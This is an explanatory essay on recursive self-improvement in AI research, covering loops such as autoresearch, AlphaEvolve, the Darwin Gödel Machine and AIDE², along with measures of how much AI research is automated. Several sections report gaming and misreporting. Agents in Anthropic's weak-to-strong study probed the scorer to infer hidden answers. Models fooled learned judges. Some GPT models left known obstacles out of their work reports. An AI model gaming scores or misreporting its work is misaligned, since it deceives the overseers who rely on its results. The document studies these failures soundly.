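In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the technology writer Salvaggio (2026) questions the word "self". Agents that work together are often copies of one trained model, and Salvaggio compares a closed loop of such copies to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, amplifying the same sound on each pass until only noise is left. Copies that learn only from one another could likewise settle on the same tasks and ideas. For improvements to build up, something has to supply variety, and something has to judge which variations are better.

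In coding and mathematics, a computer can often check whether an answer is correct. Salvaggio attributes much of the recent progress in both fields to training on answers checked this way, but doubts that the progress extends to the other abilities a system would need to improve itself.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, treats every improvement loop as a bet that some signal can replace human judgement. It ranks these signals by reliability, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's opinion of its own work at the bottom. Researchers have demonstrated stronger self-improvement where the signal is more reliable. In nearly all the papers, people still audited the outcomes. The survey could not cover AI companies' unpublished work, which probably includes some of the most advanced.

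One study in the survey found something like the convergence that worries Salvaggio. Nine language models revised literary translations in seven language pairs. Their revisions improved fluency and style more than accuracy, and pulled the text towards each model's usual way of writing instead of correcting the draft's errors.

Salvaggio also cites *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which found that agents could do the engineering for two research projects but made little progress on the research questions.

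Patel answers this kind of objection by arguing that AI research has plenty of measures a machine can check. Researchers can test how well a model predicts unseen text, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. Improvements also tend to carry over from one task to another. Researchers designed the transformer, the network architecture behind today's language models, for translation, but it also proved good at generating text and images.

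Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objects that before a system can improve on a measure, somebody has to define it and make sure the system can't game it. Patel's answer works best for pretraining, where predicting text is the ability that training is meant to improve. It is less convincing when the research problem is to decide which ability a model lacks and how to measure it. Chen and colleagues similarly distinguish between finding out whether an idea worked, which a better checker can help with, and choosing which ideas to test, which it can't.

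The comparison with a microphone applies to a system that gets no outside input, but a well-funded AI could buy new data, use models from several developers and consult people who disagree with it. Its experiments would also produce information that none of its copies had. Salvaggio accepts that developers could supply this variety, but thinks it would take a very different set-up from giving many copies a list of automatically graded tasks. With all these additions, the system improving itself would be a whole research organisation, not an AI alone.

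Salvaggio overstates one of the criticised forecasts by quoting Patel as predicting that AI will match the best human AI researchers in "a couple of months". Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, wrote that this was a couple of years away, possibly only a couple of months.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. They count it as a "normal" technology, a class that includes ones as important as electricity and the internet. The publisher O'Reilly quotes Narayanan as saying that new technology spreads slowly because people have to learn new skills and change how they work, and that he did not think recursive self-improvement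 would be an exception.

In September 2026 Narayanan commented on Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI now completes. He argued that people were treating several claims as one. A company can delegate tasks to AI without fully automating them, and it can automate every task without automating the process that connects them. An automated process may not produce faster progress, and faster progress may not lead to recursive self-improvement, let alone an intelligence explosion.

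Narayanan's main precedent is software engineering. A year earlier, many people had expected that once AI wrote nearly all the code, software output would explode and engineers would become obsolete. Many companies have since reached roughly that point. They still need engineers, they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much better off their users are. He expects something similar in other intellectual work, with AI doing whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task, and people doing the work in between, which is hard to define but still essential.

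Narayanan also points out that individual scientists have become more productive while collective progress has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and their ideas grow more alike. He thinks it is probably too early to tell whether this will hurt companies that rely on AI for research.

Slow adoption in hospitals or law firms would not necessarily slow the loop, since AI developers can use a better model in their own research immediately. The software precedent is harder to dismiss, because those companies had already adopted AI and still saw only moderate gains. But people were doing the work between tasks in those companies, and AI may learn to do that too. Anthropic suggests that models may eventually acquire the judgement researchers use, just as they acquired the ability to explain jokes.

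In his July 2026 keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan defends the normal-technology view as correct unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He does not expect one because he thinks the bottlenecks lie outside the AI system. Anthropic agrees that some do, since no amount of intelligence can immediately reveal what a drug does over decades of use. That would delay a fast loop's effects on medicine, but it would delay the loop itself only if building the next AI also required knowledge that can only be gathered slowly from the outside world.

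## What experiments with self-improving systems have shown

Programs that revise themselves are older than language models. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's EURISKO used some of its rules of thumb to rewrite others, and its fleet designs won Lenat a national war-game tournament two years running. One rule earned a high rating by adding its name to the credits for other rules' discoveries. In 2023, the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP) used a language model to rewrite a short program for improving other programs. According to *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), the rewritten program was better at this than the original when it ran on GPT-4, but not on GPT-3.5 or Mixtral.

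Most of the evidence is recent. In the survey by Chen, Wang and Qu, which goes back to 2024, 74% of the papers appeared in 2026. Nearly all the surveyed papers describe what Chen, Wang and Qu call bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside measure of success. Very few systems both run without human review and change the measure itself.

### One loop, step by step

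Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a small project called autoresearch in March 2026. In it, an AI agent tries to improve the code that trains a small language model. The agent may edit any of the training code, but not the file that prepares the data and computes the score. A person writes the agent's instructions and revises them between runs.

One round goes like this:

1. Propose. The agent picks a change to try. In one round it decided to halve the batch size, which is the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment to its weights, from about 524,000 tokens to 262,000.
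2. Edit. The agent makes the change in the training code.
3. Run. The new code trains a model for exactly five minutes.
4. Score. A fixed program measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen. The unit is bits per byte, and a lower number means better prediction.
5. Keep or discard. If the score has improved, the edited code becomes the starting point for the next round. If not, the agent restores the old code.

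Halving the batch size let the model make more adjustments in its five minutes of training. The score improved, so the agent kept the change. The blog Garry's List includes it among 15 changes kept from 83 experiments. At about 12 experiments an hour, an agent can run roughly 100 overnight.

In a longer run, the agent carried out 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, or fewer than 3 per 100 experiments, according to Fortune (2026). Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, which trained 11% faster. *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* reports that the time the model took to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80 hours.

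The test on a larger model matters because a change that helps a model learn quickly at first can count as an improvement under the five-minute limit, but might do nothing in a longer run or even make the model worse. The changes did carry over to the larger model, though that model was still small. The loop also did not change the agent. In the notation used earlier, X was the training code, and I, the improver, was the same in round 700 as in round 1.

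### Better results from an unchanged researcher

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses a similar cycle but keeps many candidate programs at once. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores the results. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, the system draws earlier programs from a database and has language models modify them. The evaluator runs and ranks the new versions, and the best of the correct ones go into the database. Keeping varied programs makes the search less likely to get stuck on one idea.

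Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to speed up a matrix-multiplication routine for training its Gemini models. The company reported that the routine ran 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so a Gemini model helped to train its successors. Chen, Wang and Qu call AlphaEvolve the clearest existing example of AI output feeding back into AI development.

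AlphaEvolve made one routine 23% faster but cut total training time by only 1%, so the routine must have taken up about a twentieth of that time. By Amdahl's law, even an instant version would have saved only about 5%. To speed up training substantially, AlphaEvolve would have to find many such improvements in different parts of the process.

AlphaEvolve also needs a lot of human preparation. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes specialists who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. It closed about half the gap in test error between a simple probe and the best possible one. The researchers typically began with a small run and worked out why results on fresh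 data lagged behind the score before starting a larger one.

Anthropic gave its agents more freedom in a study that it published in April 2026. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The question stands in for a problem that people may face when they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The researchers used two small open models, with about 0.5 billion and 4 billion weights. They measured success as

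share of the gap closed = (S − W) / (C − W)

where W is the weak model's score, C is the strong model's score after training on correct answers, and S is its score after training with only the weak model's help. A result of 0 means the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 means that the lack of correct answers cost it nothing.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and closed 23% of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then closed 97% of it in five days. The agents proposed ideas, trained models, analysed the results and shared their findings on a common forum. Their work took a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

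The comparison makes the agents look somewhat better than they are. They worked far more hours than the two people, and they could invent new methods instead of tuning old ones. People also chose the problem and the scoring method, and gave each agent a different research direction to start from. Without these different directions, the agents soon converged on a few ideas such as self-training, improved more slowly and ended with a lower score.

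The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another promising one worked only on mathematics. The researchers then tried one of the stronger methods, which had closed 78% of the gap, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It added half a point, which was within noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of eliciting the larger model's judgements was too simple, so the method may still work. They also found that the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of the particular models and data used in the experiments. An AI system building its successor would face the same difficulty, because it would have to test most ideas on small models before using them on a large one.

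### Agents that rewrite their own harness

In 2007 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. Nobody can produce such proofs for most changes to a real AI system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test of whether the change helps.

One self-improving system began with a simple coding agent that could run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picked an agent from an archive, and that agent read the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. The new version then attempted 10 programming tasks, and if it could still edit code, it joined the archive and attempted 50 more. Only the strongest versions went on to a set of 200 tasks. High-scoring agents with few descendants were most likely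 to be picked, but any agent in the archive could be.

The agents could change their tools, instructions and way of working, but not the model's weights, the benchmark, or the rules for choosing which agents would produce new versions. Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%. In a separate run, the score on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Each task's own software tests determined whether an answer was right.

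Many of the changes were ones a human engineer might make. The agents learned to replace a specific piece of text instead of rewriting a whole file, and to make several attempts at a task before choosing one. The improvements also carried over to another model. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the starting harness scored 19% on SWE-bench and the evolved one scored 59.5%. Anthropic reports that newer models have since come close to a perfect score on SWE-bench, so improving the harness was only one of several ways to raise the score.

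A system that kept only its latest version did less well than one that kept an archive of earlier versions, because one bad change made later improvements harder. The ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent included two versions that scored worse than their own parents.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI that aimed at something closer to AI research. It has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on tasks such as training a model, designing an algorithm for a combinatorial problem or improving another agent's harness. It keeps trying until it has used up a fixed budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code, and the new version attempts the same tasks with the same budget. AIDE² keeps the rewrite only if the new version beats the best score so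 far.

The research agent works from a public score for each task. The outer loop then computes the final score by grading the finished solutions on data the agent never sees. The fixed budget prevents a version from winning simply by using more computing power.

AIDE² ran for eight days without human help. It tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, raising the score from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own production agent, which people had spent two years developing, scored 0.749. The final version matched or beat the production agent on four benchmarks that had not been used in the selection. One of the largest gains was in weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the tasks in the run. However, the version from step 47 did better than the final one on two of the four benchmarks.

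The main changes were to search and memory. The starting agent always refined its best solution so far. The final version divided its effort among five broad approaches, and every five steps it tried a different approach on the best solution. It also read a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history, which made its prompts 7 to about 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark, and left more of the budget for new attempts.

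Weco's production agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, wrote all 99 rewrites of the research agent. The research agent went through seven successive improvements, but the production agent that made them did not change.

Unlike those two systems, A-Evolve-Training retrained a model, which is what most people mean by building a successor. The system, covered in Chen, Wang and Qu's survey, ran the later stages of training for a model with 30 billion weights, through four rounds over several weeks, without human intervention. It chose changes to the data and the training recipe, launched the runs and decided what to keep. Its model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, against 0.87 for the best human entry, and came eighth out of roughly 4,000. People set the objective and the range of permitted changes, and the system's creators do not present the result as recursive self-improvement.

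### Is the improved system a better improver?

All of these systems produced something better than they started with, but a recursive loop also needs a better improver.

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* treats a higher coding score as a sign that an agent has become better at improving itself, because rewriting an agent's code is itself a coding task. Later work casts doubt on this assumption. Chen, Zhu and Zheng point to evidence that a coding agent's own score can diverge from its descendants' scores. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), therefore guides its search by how well an agent's whole line of descendants performs.

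Zhang and colleagues compared their full system with a version in which the original agent wrote every modification, however good the newer agents had become. That version's early gains soon tapered off, and the full system overtook it. So letting newer agents write the modifications helped over the whole run. But the two versions ended up working on different agents, and some agents may be easier to improve than others.

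Chen, Zhu and Zheng give a small example of why this matters. Suppose agents A and B both score zero, and any improver would add 0.1 to A's score and 0.8 to B's. If an old improver worked on A and a new one on B, the new one would look eight times as effective, although the two were equally good. The fair test is the matched comparison described earlier, with identical starting agents and equal budgets.

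Few studies have run the fair test. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 114 studies, of which 90 describe their own system as recursively self-improving. Of those 90, 26 claim to have produced a system that is better at making improvements. Among these 26, 23 report a related comparison, but only four run the fair test. The AIDE² team also ran one, although they do not claim that their system became better at making improvements.

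| System | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| STOP | The original and the self-improved program, on the same tasks | Better with GPT-4, but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral |
| MetaRSI | The original and the updated improver, on copies of one system | The updated improver added 7.2 points, the original 4.9 |
| Sivia | The initial and the learned method of updating an agent's skill | The learned method did better |
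| MASS | Two generations of a model, as designers of workflows | The later generation did better |
| AIDE² | The version from step 47 and Weco's production agent, as the outer agent | Final scores of 0.780 and 0.782, inconclusive |

MetaRSI gives the clearest positive result, because both improvers had the same budget and the researchers kept the test data sealed. The MASS result is weaker than it looks, because one model acted as agent, judge and designer, and the gains came from scores given by AI judges. MASS showed no improvement on two benchmarks that check answers by running code.

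The AIDE² test is the most relevant to AI research. Srikanth and colleagues put the version from step 47 in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the production agent that had created it. Each ran three times for 50 steps, and both started with the same research agent to improve. The new version approached its final score after about 20 steps, while the production agent took about 40. But the results varied so much between runs that the researchers couldn't conclude which was better, and they said it would cost too much to do enough runs to find out. At most, the test shows that an AI-designed agent did about as well in this role as one that people had developed over two years.

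One successful comparison would be far from an intelligence explosion, which would require later improvers to beat earlier ones repeatedly over several generations. Two other studies in the audit tested improvers from successive rounds on the same starting system and found that the later ones did better, but neither stated that the budgets were equal. In another survey of the field from September 2026, Wu, Xu and colleagues conclude that, in limited settings, some systems have improved how they make later updates, but they found none whose improvement reliably accelerates.

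The audit covers only papers that use the term "recursive self-improvement" or something close to it, so it leaves out similar work under other names and work that companies keep private. An AI model did much of the initial classification and made errors. The counts of improver tests are more dependable because an independent coder checked them.

### Why the scorer limits the loop

A loop keeps whatever scores well, so it can only be as good as its scoring. Even an honest score causes trouble if it is noisy. Suppose a system tries N changes, none of which helps, and keeps any change that beats the best score so far. The first change has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the original by luck. The next has to be the highest of three scores, so its chance is 1 in 3, and so on. The expected number of "improvements" is

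1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1)

If all 99 changes were useless, an average of 4.2 would still be accepted by luck. Chen, Zhu and Zheng derive this figure by assuming that the errors are independent, which is not quite true of real systems. AIDE² accepted seven of its 99 rewrites, and two further runs accepted two and four. The number of accepted rewrites is therefore weak evidence of progress by itself. The results on the four outside benchmarks are much stronger evidence, because luck in the selection would not carry over to them.

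Of the 90 studies that claim recursive self-improvement, only 60% tested the final system on tasks that had played no part in selection. When a person classified a random sample of these papers, the figure was 45%. Only 22% ran their whole self-improvement loop at least twice and tested the results.

A system can also learn to raise its score without doing the intended work, as Anthropic's weak-to-strong study documents. The researchers had removed the correct answers from the agents' computers, and the agents could only submit predictions and receive a score. Agents used the scores to work out the answers. For a question with two possible answers, an agent submitted its predictions twice, changing only its answer to that question. The version that scored higher contained the right answer. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about.

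The agents found other shortcuts. In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. In coding, they ran the programs to see which ones worked, so they needed no help from the weak model. They also trained many models from different random starting points and kept those that happened to score best. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when the researchers blocked some, the agents found others. The researchers used chat data for the main result because it was harder to game. But the agents could submit unlimited attempts, so the test data guided their search as well as measuring its success.

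Limiting the number of submissions stopped the gaming only when the limit was very strict, such as about 10 submissions over hundreds of hours of work. At any practical limit, the agents used their submissions more carefully but kept using the same tricks.

Learned judges create a further problem, because a model can learn which answers its judge accepts, whether or not they are correct. In one self-play experiment that Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers, so checking with another AI offered little protection. A robot project had similar trouble with a simpler scorer, which counted a reach as successful if the arm came within a set distance of its target. The robot learned to stop exactly at that distance. The loop ran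 for 123 rounds and kept accepting changes, but the robot never completed the task.

Gains can also be real but much smaller on tasks other than those used to guide the improvement. The Mendel Gödel Machine, another coding system, raised its accuracy from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 tasks that guided its evolution, but gained only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two outside benchmarks. A system that trains models to read heart recordings gained 13.07, 3.01 and then 0.38 points in successive rounds on seven outside benchmarks. Its error rate on the data that guided its training fell from about 40% to 21% over those rounds, but by the last one it was getting worse on three of the seven benchmarks.

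Without an outside check, progress can nearly stop. Chen, Wang and Qu describe an experiment in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, as the models increasingly reworded what they already had. A single outside check in the third round was enough to restart progress. Nobody yet knows how much outside information a self-improvement loop needs to keep improving.

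Researchers have concentrated on problems that a computer can check. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) counted 45 self-improvement systems, and 31 of them improved against a target such as a set of software tests or a list of correct answers. There is no such target for choosing which ideas to investigate.

Better design can make a score harder to game. AIDE² hid the data behind its final scores, and its agents became less prone to gaming as the run went on. Srikanth and colleagues measured reward hacking on a separate set of tasks, in which agents wrote fast routines for graphics chips. They put each routine into a real training program to see whether the speed-up survived. Reward hacking occurred in 55% of cases with the starting agent and 32% with the final one, compared with 39% for Weco's production agent. The final agent had also repaired a scoring script that crashed whenever one test failed.

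A-Evolve-Training is the most encouraging example. Partway through, its internal score kept reaching new highs while its public leaderboard results stayed flat. The system detected that the internal score had become misleading and began to treat a high score as a reason to reject a candidate. It could detect the problem only because it could compare the internal score with the leaderboard.

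## Which parts of AI research the systems can do now

The systems in those experiments worked on problems that people had chosen and could score automatically. Staff at a frontier AI company also decide what to investigate, keep large training runs going and work out what puzzling results mean. An AI system could be excellent at one of these jobs and poor at another, so it helps to list what the work involves.

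Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers one. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and the title refers to a database of about 1,000 American jobs that economists use to study automation. The list has more than sixty tasks, in six phases:

1. Decide what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
2. Design research ideas and engineering plans.
3. Build code and datasets.
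4. Run training and tests, and keep the chips and public services working.
5. Analyse experiments, models and other people's research.
6. Communicate findings, feedback and decisions.

Epoch AI also rates each task by how much of it current AI systems do:

| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Helps now and then, for example by looking things up |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person does most of it and reviews everything |
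| 3 | Does large parts under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together |
| 4 | Leads: does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective" and warns that future systems might improve AI in ways that don't resemble today's research and that its list would miss. Even so, OpenAI has since used the six phases to describe its own research, and Anthropic has used the ratings.

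### Building and running experiments

Every time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The new version has to pass the same correctness checks as the old one. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

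A 52-fold speed-up is possible only if the starting code spends about 98% of its time on work that better code can avoid. Frontier training runs are so expensive that engineers have already removed much of the waste, so the result does not mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times faster. If the chips in a real run spend 40% of their time on arithmetic that the training method requires, removing every other delay would make the run only 2.5 times faster. Anthropic also warns that the result depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving on Gemini's training time is a better guide to how much time one improvement to production code saves.

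The comparison between models is more useful, because the task and the checks stayed the same. In eleven months, Claude's result went from slightly below the skilled researcher's to far above it. The researcher spent at most a working day on the task, though, and a person with a week would presumably get further. The test also suits AI unusually well, because the goal is fixed and the score comes from timing.

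Anthropic tracks how often Claude succeeds in its staff's coding sessions. On open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judges each session, and counts it as a success only if Claude clearly did the job without needing correction. But staff choose which problems to give Claude, so a change in their choices could also affect the rate.

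One of those problems came from the running phase. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and very little explanation. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option responsible. It then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates it would normally have taken two to three days.

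OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar change. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance has fallen this year, and one team has stopped holding them. Researchers also post fewer questions in one of the main internal support channels, and as far as OpenAI knows, they have not moved those questions to another human-run channel. Between January and August 2026, researchers' use of agents grew in every category of research work, notably in technical help and in monitoring training runs.

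### Analysing and reporting results

CORE-Bench is a benchmark for one part of analysis, reproducing a published paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and were scoring near the maximum fifteen months later. In these tasks, the model has a published result to check against. Judging whether a surprising new result is a real effect, a bug or luck is harder, and CORE-Bench does not test it.

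A broader trial gave less impressive results. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, according to its summary in *Our latest work*. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of general ability. Epoch AI studies frontier models but does not build them, so the trial is probably better evidence about analysis and writing than about engineering.

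There is much less evidence about communication, and some of it is worrying. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that these two models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. A person or agent who trusted such a report might build on an experiment that had partly failed. Epoch AI suggests that some tasks in this phase could disappear, because AI systems may not need to write one another memos. The people responsible for the systems would still need accurate reports.

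### Designing experiments and choosing between them

Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) found that researchers expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. So far they have been right. In 2026 one Anthropic employee said that people usually have the ideas, and models implement and test them about ten times faster than before.

AI systems can now design experiments when someone else sets the problem, as agents did in Anthropic's weak-supervisor study. Agents did much worse on the more open-ended projects that Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave them.

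Anthropic has tried to measure one kind of research judgement directly. It looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers were working with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as why a model scored badly on a benchmark. In each session it found a moment where the researcher took a detour that sent the work off course for a while, 129 moments in all. Anthropic showed various Claude models only the work before the detour and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then decided whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step.

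Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher's decision had room for improvement, so the result does not show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

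A rough calculation shows how much the selection matters. Let d be the share of a researcher's decisions that are detours, and suppose the two results hold for all decisions of each kind. The model would then make the better choice in a share of cases equal to

0.64d + 0.20(1 − d)

If one in ten of the researcher's decisions were a detour, the model would win about 24% of the time. It would win more than half the time only if over two-thirds were detours. This calculation is only an illustration, because real decisions don't divide neatly into good and bad, and the 20% figure describes the models in general.

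Another problem is that the AI judge, Claude, might favour suggestions that another Claude wrote. The second set of moments was partly a check on this. A judge that always preferred Claude's suggestions would have chosen them there too, so the bias cannot be that strong, though a milder one could still have added a few points. The judge could also see what the researcher's choice had led to, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion, which might have looked sensible and still led to a detour.

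The rise from 51% to 64% is more trustworthy than either figure alone because both models were tested on the same selection of 129 moments. With so few moments, each figure could be off by about 8 points in either direction by chance. The improvement is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The test also covers only a small part of what Epoch AI includes under "decide". Each model had to choose the next step in an investigation that a person had already started. It did not have to choose which investigation to start, when to abandon one, or how to divide a company's chips among several investigations.

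### How much work the companies hand over

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated research intern, a goal it had set a year earlier. It defines this as a system that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled person several days. Under this definition, a person still chooses and specifies the task. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher, also under human supervision, by March 2028.

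By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, explains why this does not make researchers 3.1 times more productive. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so the figure means 24.8 hours of agent time per human workday. One researcher can run several agents at once, and those agents can start others, whose time also counts. Hours that agents waste count as much as productive ones.

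Use also varied widely between people. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had done what researchers asked, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. From January to July, success rates generally rose. But in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to intervene at least once. The agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex. An assistant that needs occasional correction can still save a researcher a great deal of time, but AI systems improving their successors without people would need another source of corrections.

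OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's phases, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. This is weaker evidence about AI's judgement than it seems, because OpenAI counted tokens. A decision to drop a project might take one sentence, while the code for its replacement might run to thousands of lines, so even an AI system that made every decision could produce very little planning text. OpenAI's description of who does what is better evidence. OpenAI reports that people still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

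Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, the figure cited earlier as evidence for a fast loop. "Led" means a rating of 4 on Epoch AI's scale. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, explains how Anthropic arrived at the figure. The company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and arranged them in a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude assigned the rating.

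More than 90% of the work rated 3 or higher, and none of it rated 5. So at least 64% was at level 3, where AI does large parts of a task but a person still makes the decisions. The steep rise from 1% in March may exaggerate the underlying change, because the figure counts only tasks that have reached level 4. If many tasks were just short of that level in March, a moderate improvement could have been enough for all of them to reach it.

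The speedup implied by the 26% depends on how the tasks are weighted. If each category counts equally, a task that staff do once a month counts as much as one that fills their week, and the 26% is not the share of time used in Amdahl's law. Claude was also rating its own contribution, so it would help to have people who know the work rate a sample of the tasks.

OpenAI also assesses its models for self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra is its first publicly released model to meet its "High" threshold, while GPT-6.2 Sol falls short. In its April 2025 safety framework, OpenAI set that threshold at the equivalent of giving each of its researchers a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Mowshowitz also discusses an "OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index", named after Epoch AI's scale of general ability. Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index* is more relevant to whether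 AI could improve its successors, because it scores models on doing the research behind a new language model by themselves, against published results, human results and frontier models. All of these measure what a model can do, so they aren't interchangeable with Anthropic's 26%, which measures what its staff actually let Claude do.

### Whether judgement is the last barrier

Anthropic considers two readings of this evidence. The first is that choosing the right problems and knowing which results to trust matter most in research, and that AI without this ability will remain a capable assistant. The second is that judgement is one more skill that AI systems lack at first and later acquire.

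Researchers put engineering ahead of ideas in 2024, and two years of rapid progress have not reversed that order. The first reading fits this order, but so does the second if judgement takes longer to learn. The better question is whether AI's judgement is improving, and on which kinds of decision.

AI systems do seem to be getting better at small research decisions. Within about six months, Claude got better at choosing the next step and much better at open-ended coding problems. Developers also have a plausible way to train this skill. They have records of many past research sessions, and a judge that knows how each one ended, like the one in Anthropic's test, could score a model's suggestions. The model might learn to get high scores from the judge without choosing well, as other systems trained with learned judges have done, but developers could sometimes check a suggestion by running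 the experiment.

Large decisions give a model much less to learn from. A company chooses a new pretraining method or research programme only occasionally, waits months for the result, and rarely finds out what the rejected option would have produced. There is little evidence yet that AI systems are getting better at these choices, and tests may not settle the question soon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an assessment of public models for METR, concludes that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

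Anthropic replies that AI rarely advances through great insights. Ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and in between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If so, a system with good judgement about next steps could make a lot of progress with only mediocre judgement about research programmes. It could also make up for poor choices by making more attempts, as long as each one was cheap.

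A fairer test would pick research decisions at random, let the model and the researcher each choose what to do, and carry out both choices. This might take a few hours of computing if the decision is the next step in a debugging session, but it could take two training runs of several months each if the decision is about a new way to pretrain a frontier model.

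## What money, software and human workers would add

An AI system that worked out how to build a better successor would still need chips to build it. The cost would depend mostly on which part of the system it tried to improve.

### What a new model costs to train

Developers describe the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The chip time in hours is

operations / (operations per second × 3,600)

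Suppose a training run takes 10²⁶ operations, a size that regulators have used to identify frontier models. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run takes about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 a chip-hour, it costs about $139 million, and finishing it in 90 days requires about 32,000 chips running continuously.

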